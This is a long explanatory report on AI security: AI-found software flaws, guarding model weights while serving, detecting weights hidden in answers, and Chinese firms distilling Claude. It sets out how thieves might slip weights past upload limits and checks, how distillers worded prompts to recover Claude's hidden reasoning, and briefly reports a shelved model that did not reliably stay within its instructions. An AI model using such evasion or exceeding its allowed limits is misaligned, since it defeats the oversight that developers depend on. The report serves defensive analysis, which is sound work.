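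Holders of secret flaws are probably already replacing some of the ones they lose. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* says the NSA has been using the model for attack. Spyware companies already replaced flaws routinely before AI. According to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*, the NSO Group reportedly kept several exploits and switched between them as patches arrived. Such a company can keep its access to phones even if each flaw lasts only a few months.

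Experts disagree about whether the supply of new flaws will last. The cryptographer Matthew Green has argued that software companies may use AI to repair flaws so thoroughly that governments run short of them (Ofonagoro, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, 2026). Luna Tong, who has worked for two firms that developed exploits for governments, expects a temporary "gold rush" followed by scarcity (Assodigitale, *Matthew Green*, 2026). Others think AI will help researchers find more complex flaws (SC Media, *Cryptography expert*).

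Exploit prices may help show whether Axelrod and Iliev or Green is right. Axelrod and Iliev expected more searching to make exploits cheaper, because new software would keep supplying flaws and each would be worth less. If Green is right, the best exploits should eventually become scarce and expensive.

The American disclosure procedure may also have to change. It asks officials to weigh each flaw separately, which is possible with dozens of flaws but hardly with thousands. In September 2026, *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argued that the coming flood of AI-found flaws requires a new approach. Michael Daniel had overseen the earlier version of the procedure as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. The government has promised a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on AI-found flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*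 (Geller, 2026), experts called the promises overblown but said the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first.

The less time a flaw is likely to stay secret, the stronger the case for disclosing it, as well as for using it early. If defenders will probably find the flaw within months, an agency loses little by reporting it now, and people can start installing the patch before someone else attacks.

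## Serving an AI model: copies of the weights and how they are guarded

An exploit has to reach the victim's computer, where the victim's experts may find a copy, but an AI model's weights stay on the servers that produce its answers. A thief has more places to steal the weights from when those servers are spread over more sites, and more outgoing text to hide them in when the model has more customers.

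### Why one copy is not enough

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chips first process the whole question in a single pass. They then use the model's weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token, the server picks one, and the chips repeat the calculation with that token added. A 500-token answer takes about 500 rounds. The chips need the weights in every round, so they have to hold the weights in their own fast memory.

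DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they fill 671 gigabytes (GB), far more than a single chip can hold. *DeepSeek R1*, a guide from the makers of the widely used program vLLM, describes how to spread one copy over the eight chips of one server. The model uses only 37 billion weights for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so all of them have to be ready.

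A company runs as many of these copies as demand requires. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints figures that DeepSeek published for its own service over the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025. DeepSeek used about 227 servers on average for R1 and a sister model, V3, and 278 at the peak. Each server had eight chips, so the peak was 2,224 chips.

The number of copies depends on how DeepSeek arranged the servers. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), it used groups of four servers to read questions and groups of eighteen to write answers, and each group split one full copy of the weights among its chips. The 278 servers would have held 15 full copies if they had all been writing answers, and 69 if they had all been reading questions. The true number for the two models together was in between, because DeepSeek needed both kinds of group.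 If each server had held its own copy, as in vLLM's guide, there would have been 278.

Spreading a copy of the model over more machines gives some protection, because a thief who copied everything on one server in a group of eighteen would have only part of the model. DeepSeek did this for speed and had no need to protect its weights, which anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights secret has to fit them into chips in the same way.

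DeepSeek also ran fewer copies at night, when fewer people were asking questions, and moved some of the servers to research and training. If a company with secret weights did the same, machines that held the weights in the afternoon would be running researchers' experiments a few hours later.

### One model on several clouds

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that customers could buy access to Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also offered special versions of its models for American national security work in Amazon's separate clouds for secret and top-secret material. The strongest of these was based on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

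When access to a model is sold in four ways, the weights are probably held in data centres that belong to several companies, each with its own network and staff. There may be fewer than four sets of data centres, since a cloud company can pass requests on to another company's servers.

The chips may differ too. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an essay on Substack, describes models running on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, each with a different security design. It concludes that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. It also predicts that American cloud companies will run more data centres in partner countries, because the US government wants to export complete AI systems.

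### How much risk the copies add

The figures here are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that thieves have a 0.2 per cent chance each month of stealing the weights from any one site. The probability that a single site gets through a year without a theft is 0.998^12, or about 98 per cent. If a company has twenty such sites, each guarded separately, the probability that all of them get through the year is 0.998^240, or about 62 per cent.

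In the terms of Axelrod's model, the secret's persistence over a year would be 0.98 if the company kept the weights at one site and did not serve the model. If it needed all twenty sites to serve the model, the stealth would be 0.62. A year's use therefore adds 0.36 to the risk of theft, so serving the model is worthwhile if the year's gain is more than 36 per cent of the loss from a theft. That loss is less than the model's whole value, because the company can still run its own copies after a theft.

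To bring twenty sites back to 98 per cent, the company would have to cut the monthly risk at each from 0.2 to 0.01 per cent.

Extra copies of the weights add much less risk of theft than extra sites do. Servers in one data centre share the same doors, network boundary and administrators, and a thief who gets past these needs only one copy. If DeepSeek's servers had all been in one building, it would have made little difference to a thief whether they held 15 copies or 69. Extra machines still add some risk, because they bring more repairs, more discarded parts and more outgoing traffic.

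Separate sites are not fully independent either. They may run the same software, so that one flaw exposes them all, or the same administrators may have access to every site. For a given risk at each site, these shared weaknesses make a theft somewhere less likely, because failures tend to happen together. If all the risk were shared, the chance of a year without a theft would be 98 per cent for twenty sites, the same as for one. If half of each site's monthly risk were shared and half were its own, the chance for twenty sites would be about 78 per cent.

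One poorly guarded site can add more risk than all the others combined. Suppose nineteen sites each have a 0.01 per cent monthly risk of theft, and the twentieth, perhaps a small data centre run by a new partner, has a risk of 1 per cent. The chance of a year without a theft would be 98 per cent for the nineteen sites alone, but 87 per cent for all twenty. A company that wants to serve its model more widely should therefore worry more about its least secure site than about the number of sites.

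### Weights and ideas

Weights are still easier to guard than the knowledge of how to make them. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can centralise its weights on secured servers, but not its algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper. These are in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, and they can leak through a conversation or a screen that a visitor happens to see.

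Better AI techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who learned a year's worth of these techniques could get the same performance with about a third of the computing. Experts RAND consulted thought it highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill to learn such secrets through human spies or careless talk. The main defence is to let few people know everything, but this also makes it harder for researchers to work together.

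Weights are easier to guard than techniques when they are centralised, but serving a model from twenty sites on several clouds loses some of that advantage. The company can still list the sites, inspect them and close the least secure, whereas it can't make a former employee forget a technique. Someone who steals the weights can also learn some of the techniques from them.

### Sealed chips

Encryption protects weights while they are on a disk or moving between data centres, because a thief can't read them without the key. But chips can't calculate with encrypted numbers at any useful speed, so the weights are in memory in readable form whenever the model is answering questions, which a popular model does all the time.

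Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by sealing off part of the hardware. In the process the chip maker NVIDIA describes, the model arrives encrypted, and the hardware must prove cryptographically that the sealed area is secure before a separate service sends the key straight into protected memory. The chips then use the unencrypted weights inside the sealed area, as the security company Irregular explains, but nobody outside it can see them, including the machine's owner. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers the use of such systems both to keep customers' data private and to protect the model.

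This defence also encourages companies to make more copies, because it lets them use machines they don't own or fully trust. NVIDIA proposes it as a way to put secret models on customers' premises, so that the customer's data stays there and the developer keeps control of the weights. But each such customer adds a site where the people who run the building have physical access to the machine.

The seal's main weakness is physical access. Researchers have shown that someone with the right equipment and enough time alone with a machine can defeat some versions of the seal. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests enclosures that destroy the chips when anyone opens them, but concedes that a state that seized a data centre might get round those too. Sealed hardware therefore adds most in a building that the owner already guards well, and is a poor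 reason to send the weights somewhere the owner can't guard.

### Limits on outgoing data

A spy could carry an Enigma key list in his pocket, but the weights of a large model may fill a terabyte (1,000 GB) or more. Redwood Research's 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued that this unusual size might make the weights much easier to secure. If the hardware lets only 100 GB a day leave the data centre, an intruder needs at least ten days to send out a terabyte, even if he controls every computer inside.

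Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind. It expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very hard to get the weights out before being detected.

But the limit can't be lower than the amount of text customers need. At about 4 bytes a token, a service that writes a billion tokens a day sends out 4 GB. The table shows how long the text takes to add up to the size of a 1 TB model.

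| Tokens written per day | Text sent out per day | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4 GB | 250 days |
| 10 billion | 40 GB | 25 days |
| 100 billion | 400 GB | 2.5 days |
| 1 trillion | 4 TB | 6 hours |

The largest companies seem to be near the bottom of the table. *Text compression can help secure model weights* guesses that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB, so a thief would need at least one day to send the weights out. A commenter on the post thought that each data centre might send out 1 to 10 TB a day, and that leading models were also 1 to 10 TB. Larger models help the defender, since a 3 TB model takes three times as long to send as a 1 TB model, but the number of users can grow much faster than model size.

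A thief could not use the whole allowance, because customers would notice if their answers stopped coming. But the company has to set the allowance above its average traffic to leave room for busy periods. If it sends out 400 GB a day and the allowance is 600 GB, a thief could take 200 GB a day without displacing any answers, and would have 1 TB in five days as long as nobody noticed the extra traffic.

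The delay is useful mainly because it gives the company time to catch the thief. Suppose its monitoring has a 1 per cent chance each day of detecting a theft in progress. A theft that takes 250 days then has about an 8 per cent chance of going undetected, while one that takes six hours almost always succeeds. Using a similar calculation, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that thieves who compress the weights first are more likely to succeed, so the times in the table overstate how long a theft would take.

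Serving a model from more sites makes a break-in more likely but slows down the theft that follows. If ten data centres each send out a tenth of the text, each can have a limit on outgoing data a tenth as high, so a thief inside only one of them needs ten times as long to copy the weights.

A thief who gets into all the sites at once, perhaps through a flaw in software they share, can take a different part of the weights from each at the same time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react. Shared software is therefore a serious danger to a defence that depends on delay, although it seemed almost reassuring in the calculation of yearly survival.

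The company can also make its own traffic smaller, because text compresses much better than weights do. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used language models to compress real chatbot conversations to about 9 per cent of their original size. If the company compressed its answers this well, and expanded them only after they had passed the limit, the six hours in the table would become nearly three days.

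They also tested a scheme in which the stronger model sends out no text. A weaker model outside the protected area drafts an answer, asks the stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about it and revises the draft, so only ten bits need to leave the protected area. This recovered 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two models on easier sets of problems, and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. But on most of the easier sets, the weaker model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so the stronger model contributed little. The LessWrong post says the method is not ready for real use.

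### Checking answers for hidden data

An intruder who controls the server can stay within the limit by hiding the weights in the model's answers, a technique known as steganography. Several tokens are usually plausible at each step, so his choice among them can carry a little data to an accomplice posing as a customer while the answers still read normally.

Rinberg and colleagues proposed a way to catch this. An honest server picks among the plausible tokens using random numbers, which a program generates from a starting number called a seed. If the company fixes the seed in advance, there is only one correct token at each step. A second, better-guarded server can then process the same question and answer and compare each token with the correct one. Checking an answer is faster than writing it because the second server can process the whole answer in one pass. However, the company has to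 put another copy of the weights on that server.

Even an honest server's output doesn't always match the check. The rounding in a chip's sums varies slightly with the order in which it adds the numbers, and when two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen. An intruder can hide data in these near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues tested models with 3 to 30 billion weights. For one of the largest, they calculated that checking would leave an intruder with less than 0.5 per cent of the capacity otherwise available. With 1,000 GB of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

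They also point out that a theft lasting months or years may not be worth completing, because the model could be out of date before the thief has all of it. Delaying a thief that long would have helped Bletchley much less, because its cipher-breaking stayed valuable for years.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a more sensitive test. It combines weak evidence, rather like the German staff officer's calculation about the tanker meetings, in which several sinkings together proved what no single one could. Between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one token that differed from the check, so one mismatch means little. The test gives more weight to mismatches where the leading tokens were not close, since rounding seldom explains those. It keeps a running score that starts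 at 1, rises if such mismatches are more common than in honest traffic, and triggers an alarm at 200.

The researchers chose these settings so that the test has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. This limit holds only if honest traffic remains similar to the sample they used to calibrate the test. A company that changes its software or attracts different customers may have to recalibrate it.

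The alarm went off in every trial with intruders who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. The researchers also tried an older rule that judges tokens one by one. It missed these intruders and raised alarms on honest traffic, although its inventors had not specified how to combine the results over time.

An intruder who knows the seed is much harder to catch, because he can stick to near-ties. The new test always caught him on one model with 32 billion weights when he hid about 0.026 bits in each token. On another, with 30 billion, it never caught him, even at 0.03 bits. Each trial covered only 250 answers, and a longer one might have caught more. At a trillion tokens a day, 0.03 bits per token comes to nearly 4 GB a day, so 1 TB would take almost nine months to leak, but a small secret, such as a password, would leak almost immediately.

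Checking answers therefore slows the theft, but growing traffic speeds it up again. If the share of each answer that can hide data undetected stays the same, ten times as many answers can carry ten times as much stolen data. Checking also does not stop a rival from training his own model on answers that contain no hidden data.

Anthropic has begun using such checks, and one of its employees, Keri Warr, co-wrote both papers on detecting hidden data. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, a prototype on the company's live service checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While building the prototype, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all token traffic inside its systems. The signatures have already revealed one very rare fault, which turned out to be harmless.

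### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by RAND in 2024, defines five levels of protection by which attackers each level should stop. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The descriptions in the table follow Rinberg and colleagues.

| Level | What it should stop |
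|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of them |

Systems at the first four security levels can "likely" stop the attackers named for their level, while at SL5, the highest, it need only be plausible that they can. RAND has since added a similar scale for insights. A company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought thieves were more likely to target the weights.

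*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which means they can defend against criminals but not against a determined state.

Anthropic makes similar claims. In its February report, it said that it aimed to protect the weights of its strongest models against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It listed ten main controls. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, staff computers can run only approved software, and people with special access to the cloud systems must log in again every hour.

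The company also said it did not claim to stop states that target it specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders". It defined these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. Serving a model more widely probably increases the number of these insiders, because every site needs people to maintain its machines.

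In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of its data centres, as it was building more of its own. Its roadmap still says it can't promise any particular level of protection against future attackers. Outsiders can do little to test these claims, partly because the company's public reports leave out details that might help a thief.

### Data centres designed to keep states out

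RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for serving models at SL5. It calls for a special building with purpose-built equipment and divides the system into strictly separate parts, so that a break-in at one doesn't give access to the rest. Data passes between parts over links called data diodes. Their hardware can carry data in only one direction, so an intruder can't reverse the flow by changing the software.

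The engineers would also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a component meets its specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody tries, a proof covers every case. RAND wants proofs for the rules the separate parts use to exchange messages. A proof can still miss an attack that the specification left out, such as one on the physical equipment.

Proofs are practical only for fairly simple systems, and changing a program can make its proof worthless. This helps explain why RAND's data centre would have few connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access. In their slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) made much the same choices for a similar problem. Their data centre has no networking and few people on site, and its users must accept delays and interruptions. They thought adding controls to a general-purpose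 data centre had "limited upside".

A popular AI service could hardly use this design, because its developer changes the software often, its customers expect answers within seconds, and many want the model to search the web. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A small agency could also set a strict limit on outgoing data. If it needed only a billion tokens a day and set the limit at that level, a thief would take 250 days to send out 1 TB. RAND says that builders could start now with proven technology, but the next steps it lists are detailed design and prototypes, so it is too early to say how well the design works or what it costs.

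*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by a separate group, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), contains draft rules for SL5 facilities in general. Its chapter *Security Architecture* requires each protected area for weights to stay within a single facility and to have a physical limit on outgoing data in case every other defence fails. Data too large for this limit must travel between areas on encrypted physical media.

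Where a network link joins two facilities, the data has to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. A thief needs both devices to fail, so independent failures make theft less likely, whereas they made it more likely in the earlier example of twenty sites, where one failure was enough. If each device independently had a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both did would be 0.01 per cent, but two devices from the same supplier might well have the same flaw.

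The American government is at an earlier stage. In July, the national standards agency, NIST, released a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and gives basic recommendations.

Anthropic has become somewhat more optimistic about isolation. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to find out how much they would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some of its serving in isolated environments soon. It had done less on the physical security those environments would need.

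Anthropic thinks AI could be doing the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims to have its protections in place in 2028 or 2029. If both dates are right, companies will serve such models for a year or more from data centres that were not built to keep out a determined state.

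## What a model's answers give away, and limits on who may use it

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities by buying its answers, as any customer does, and training another model on them. This method is called distillation. By Anthropic's count, one Chinese company used it on Claude through more than 151 million exchanges in three months of 2026. Developers now hide part of what their models write and check who their customers are. They have also kept some models from the public, though mostly for other reasons.

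### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. The work has four steps.

1. Collect prompts that call for the skill the student lacks, such as thousands of programming problems.
2. Send them to the teacher and record its answers. The record is worth more if it includes the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the result.
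3. Throw out the bad answers. A program can run code to see whether it works, and another model can grade the rest.
4. Train the student on what is left.

In the last step, a program goes through each recorded answer token by token and looks up the probability, *q*, that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The penalty is −ln *q*, which is 1.61 when *q* is 0.2 and 0.22 when *q* is 0.8. The program adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the total penalty and repeats this over the whole collection. The student then also tends to answer new questions more as the teacher would.

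AI companies routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the answers of their own larger ones. A rival can also use a company's model for other parts of training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. DeepSeek could use those grades in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a good grade.

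Just Security, a law and policy website, notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much ability passes to the student, and that the amount probably varies with the skill and with how well the rival uses the data. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the recorded answers hardly mention those subjects. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the more modest claim that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear" to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

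The teacher's safeguards don't necessarily pass to the student. Many of them are separate filters that block dangerous requests, and training on the teacher's answers doesn't copy those filters. The student may also fail to learn to refuse requests, since a rival can leave refusals out of the training data.

Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model and can run it the same day, while a distiller gets an imitation and needs a decent model to start from and enough chips to train it. But the distiller is much harder to block, because the company sells the answers he trains on. Limits on outgoing data don't stop him either, because a million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 GB, while the weights of a large model take up 1,000 GB or more.

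People have also recovered small parts of a model's weights through a public interface. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. The interface returned numerical scores for possible next tokens, and with enough of these the researchers could calculate the layer that had produced them. A final layer is of little use alone, but OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces afterwards.

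### What the developers allege

In January 2025 OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have used its data to train a rival model, but it did not explain its evidence in detail, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. Anthropic gave much more detail in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven companies: those three, plus Alibaba, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table gives Anthropic's counts.

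| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 | No figure |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
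| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one operation |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |

Anthropic had already written to two senators about Alibaba in June. In that letter, it reported 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The later count covers some of the same dates, so the two can't be added together.

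According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from data vendors. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so people there reach it through resellers, and some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax secretly set up its own reseller, which offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, to collect such conversations.

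According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek went further by forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude. They showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi or DeepSeek, and kept copies for training. This exposed sensitive information to Anthropic, an American company. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thought was probably connected with the Chinese military, uploaded material from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu to follow one person. A DeepSeek customer's requests contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

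A distiller's questions also show what it is working on. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax move nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### Replies and confirmation

Most of the accused companies have not answered in public. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the September charges, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that in June it had not replied to a Chinese state-run newspaper either. They quoted Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic accused three months later. He called distillation a widely used technique and said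 Anthropic was trying to hold China back.

China's commerce ministry answered for the companies in a statement of 9 September, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry called the American charges baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It also said American developers had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. The charge of a double standard has some force, because music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use. But the ministry did not address the fake accounts and stolen payment cards, which honest distillation doesn't need.

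The ministry was responding to a joint advisory that three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, had published the day before. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that the campaigns had run since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing had directed them. They also disputed DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training a model, saying it left out the cost of the data obtained by distillation.

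The advisory is the closest there is to independent confirmation, but the agencies may have got much of their evidence from the American companies. Unlike Anthropic, the agencies named StepFun and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic mentioned only one distillation case involving Fable, a failed attempt by Zhipu.

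Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it supports limits on selling advanced chips to China and cites distillation as a reason for them. But it based its February charges on network addresses and account data, some of which it traced to particular researchers, and other companies had seen the same customers active on their own services. Several Chinese companies very likely collected American models' answers on a large scale. It is still unclear how much this improved their models.

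### Giving answers sparingly

AI companies now have rules for their answers that are somewhat like the wartime rules for Ultra, and each costs honest customers something.

**Hiding the reasoning.** A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and a model trained on that text learns more than one trained on the answer alone. Claude now gives customers a summary of the reasoning instead, with a code that Anthropic's system can use to look up the full text if the conversation continues.

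The distillers looked for ways round this. Alibaba added an instruction to every request that made Claude write its reasoning into the answer, and another company asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the codes, started new conversations and got Claude to turn each code back into the original text. One company tried more than twelve thousand differently worded requests. Claude rejected nearly all of them, but the company used the few that worked in a much larger campaign. Editing the part of a conversation that comes before the reasoning had been a common trick, and with Fable 5.1 Anthropic stopped new accounts from doing it.

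This rule also hurts honest users. A programmer who sees only a summary has a harder time finding where the model went wrong, and an outside researcher can't check whether the summary is faithful.

**Limits on how much each customer can ask.** At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each of its 3,500 or so accounts was sending about 850. If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts. That is within reach, since Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 at once. The cap would not have affected Moonshot, which sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, or fewer than six a day from each account if it spread them evenly. A programmer with an AI coding assistant can easily send more than that in a morning, so a limit strict enough to stop Moonshot would drive away ordinary customers.

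**A company can check who its customers are.** Anthropic can require proof of identity if an account looks suspicious, and bans people who fail the check. But resellers use false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys (the passwords that let a program use the model). When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Stricter checks also exclude people with good reasons for staying anonymous, and everyone in countries the company doesn't serve.

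The company that runs a model can look for harvesting by comparing requests across accounts. A single request for careful data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of near-copies from hundreds of accounts look suspicious, especially if the accounts share a payment method or send their requests at the same times. The company combines these weak signs and tries to trace the accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together. According to Music Business Worldwide, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share what they find.

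When a company bans a distiller, he learns that it has noticed him and can work out what gave him away. The three American agencies suggested that companies avoid this by continuing to answer suspected distillers but making the answers subtly worse without telling them. Legitimate researchers would get a warning.

The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company has 10 million accounts, 10,000 of them belonging to distillers, and that its detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. It would flag 9,000 distillers' accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so more than half of the accounts given worse answers would be honest. The British had the same trouble with Boniface, the invented spy, whose reports their own side threw away.

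### Whether the rules work

The best evidence that a safeguard can stop a distiller comes from Zhipu, which wanted to copy the hacking skills of the leading American models. It began with Fable, which filters such requests more strongly than Anthropic's older models do. Anthropic says the filters spoiled so much of the data that Zhipu gave up on Fable. Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. One company's filters therefore protect its own model, but a distiller may still get what it wants from a competitor.

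Harvesting has grown despite the countermeasures. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to three companies in February and more than nine times as many to Alibaba alone for May to July. Some of the increase may come from better detection. Uren (2026) doubted that the American government's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories much, in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, published in the security newsletter *Seriously Risky Business*.

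Chinese companies can also buy old conversations from resellers, and rules about new answers don't affect those. The surest way to keep a model's answers from rivals is to let fewer people ask it questions.

### Three levels of access

A company can keep a model for its own staff, share it with selected partners, or sell it to nearly anyone. The table lists cases from 2026 and the reasons that companies or press reports gave.

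| Who can use it | Case | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests it did not reliably stay within its instructions about what it was allowed to do |
| Selected partners | Claude Mythos Preview | It could help attackers find and exploit software flaws |
| Selected testers | The full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra | They reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules |
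| Nearly anyone, in countries the company serves | Claude Fable 5, and GPT-6 Astra without its advanced cyber abilities | Filters block the most dangerous requests |

The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. If a company only uses a model internally, rivals get no answers to train on. But the weights are still on the company's servers, and a model that ignores its instructions can do harm there too.

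These reasons are all about what the companies feared outsiders might do with the model, or what the model itself might do, rather than about distillation. Anthropic's clearest argument about misuse concerns biology. A filter can block requests for known weapons, but it can't tell whether a toxin expert is designing a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic therefore concluded that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

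Restricting a model for this reason still protects it from distillers. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempt to distill Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, while all seven companies had targeted models on general sale. But distillation is only one kind of unauthorised use, and Anthropic can report only the attempts it detected. Outsiders might also reach a restricted model through a partner. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group stole AI keys from companies they had broken into, and used one of the keys for about three weeks. If a thief stole a key from a partner with access to Mythos, they could use the model until somebody noticed. Every extra partner adds to that risk, just as every extra site that holds a model's weights adds to the risk of the weights being stolen.

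Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, reports that the US Commerce Department also imposed strict limits on Mythos and Fable on 12 June, because it feared that China and other blacklisted countries would use them against the United States. Anthropic responded by switching off public access to both models worldwide until the government clarified the rules, so a measure aimed at China also cut off customers in friendly countries. Fable was back on general sale by September.

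### For and against rationing access

Releasing a model only to partners gives defenders a head start. The organisations that received Mythos Preview could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool, and everyone who installed the patches benefited. A company can also widen access later, but it can't take back answers that rivals have already recorded.

Limiting access costs the developer sales when the model is furthest ahead and customers would pay most for it. It also keeps the model from defenders outside the programme. A small hospital or water company was unlikely to be among the 40 or so organisations with Mythos Preview. It may benefit from patches to common software, but it can't use the model to check its own software.

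Fewer outsiders can test a restricted model, so the public depends more on what the company and its chosen partners report. The company also learns less about how people use the model. Anthropic called its own laboratory tests for dangerous biological uses ambiguous. It found toxin research, fake dating apps and espionage by watching how people used Claude, and would have missed most of this if only 40 trusted organisations had been using the model.

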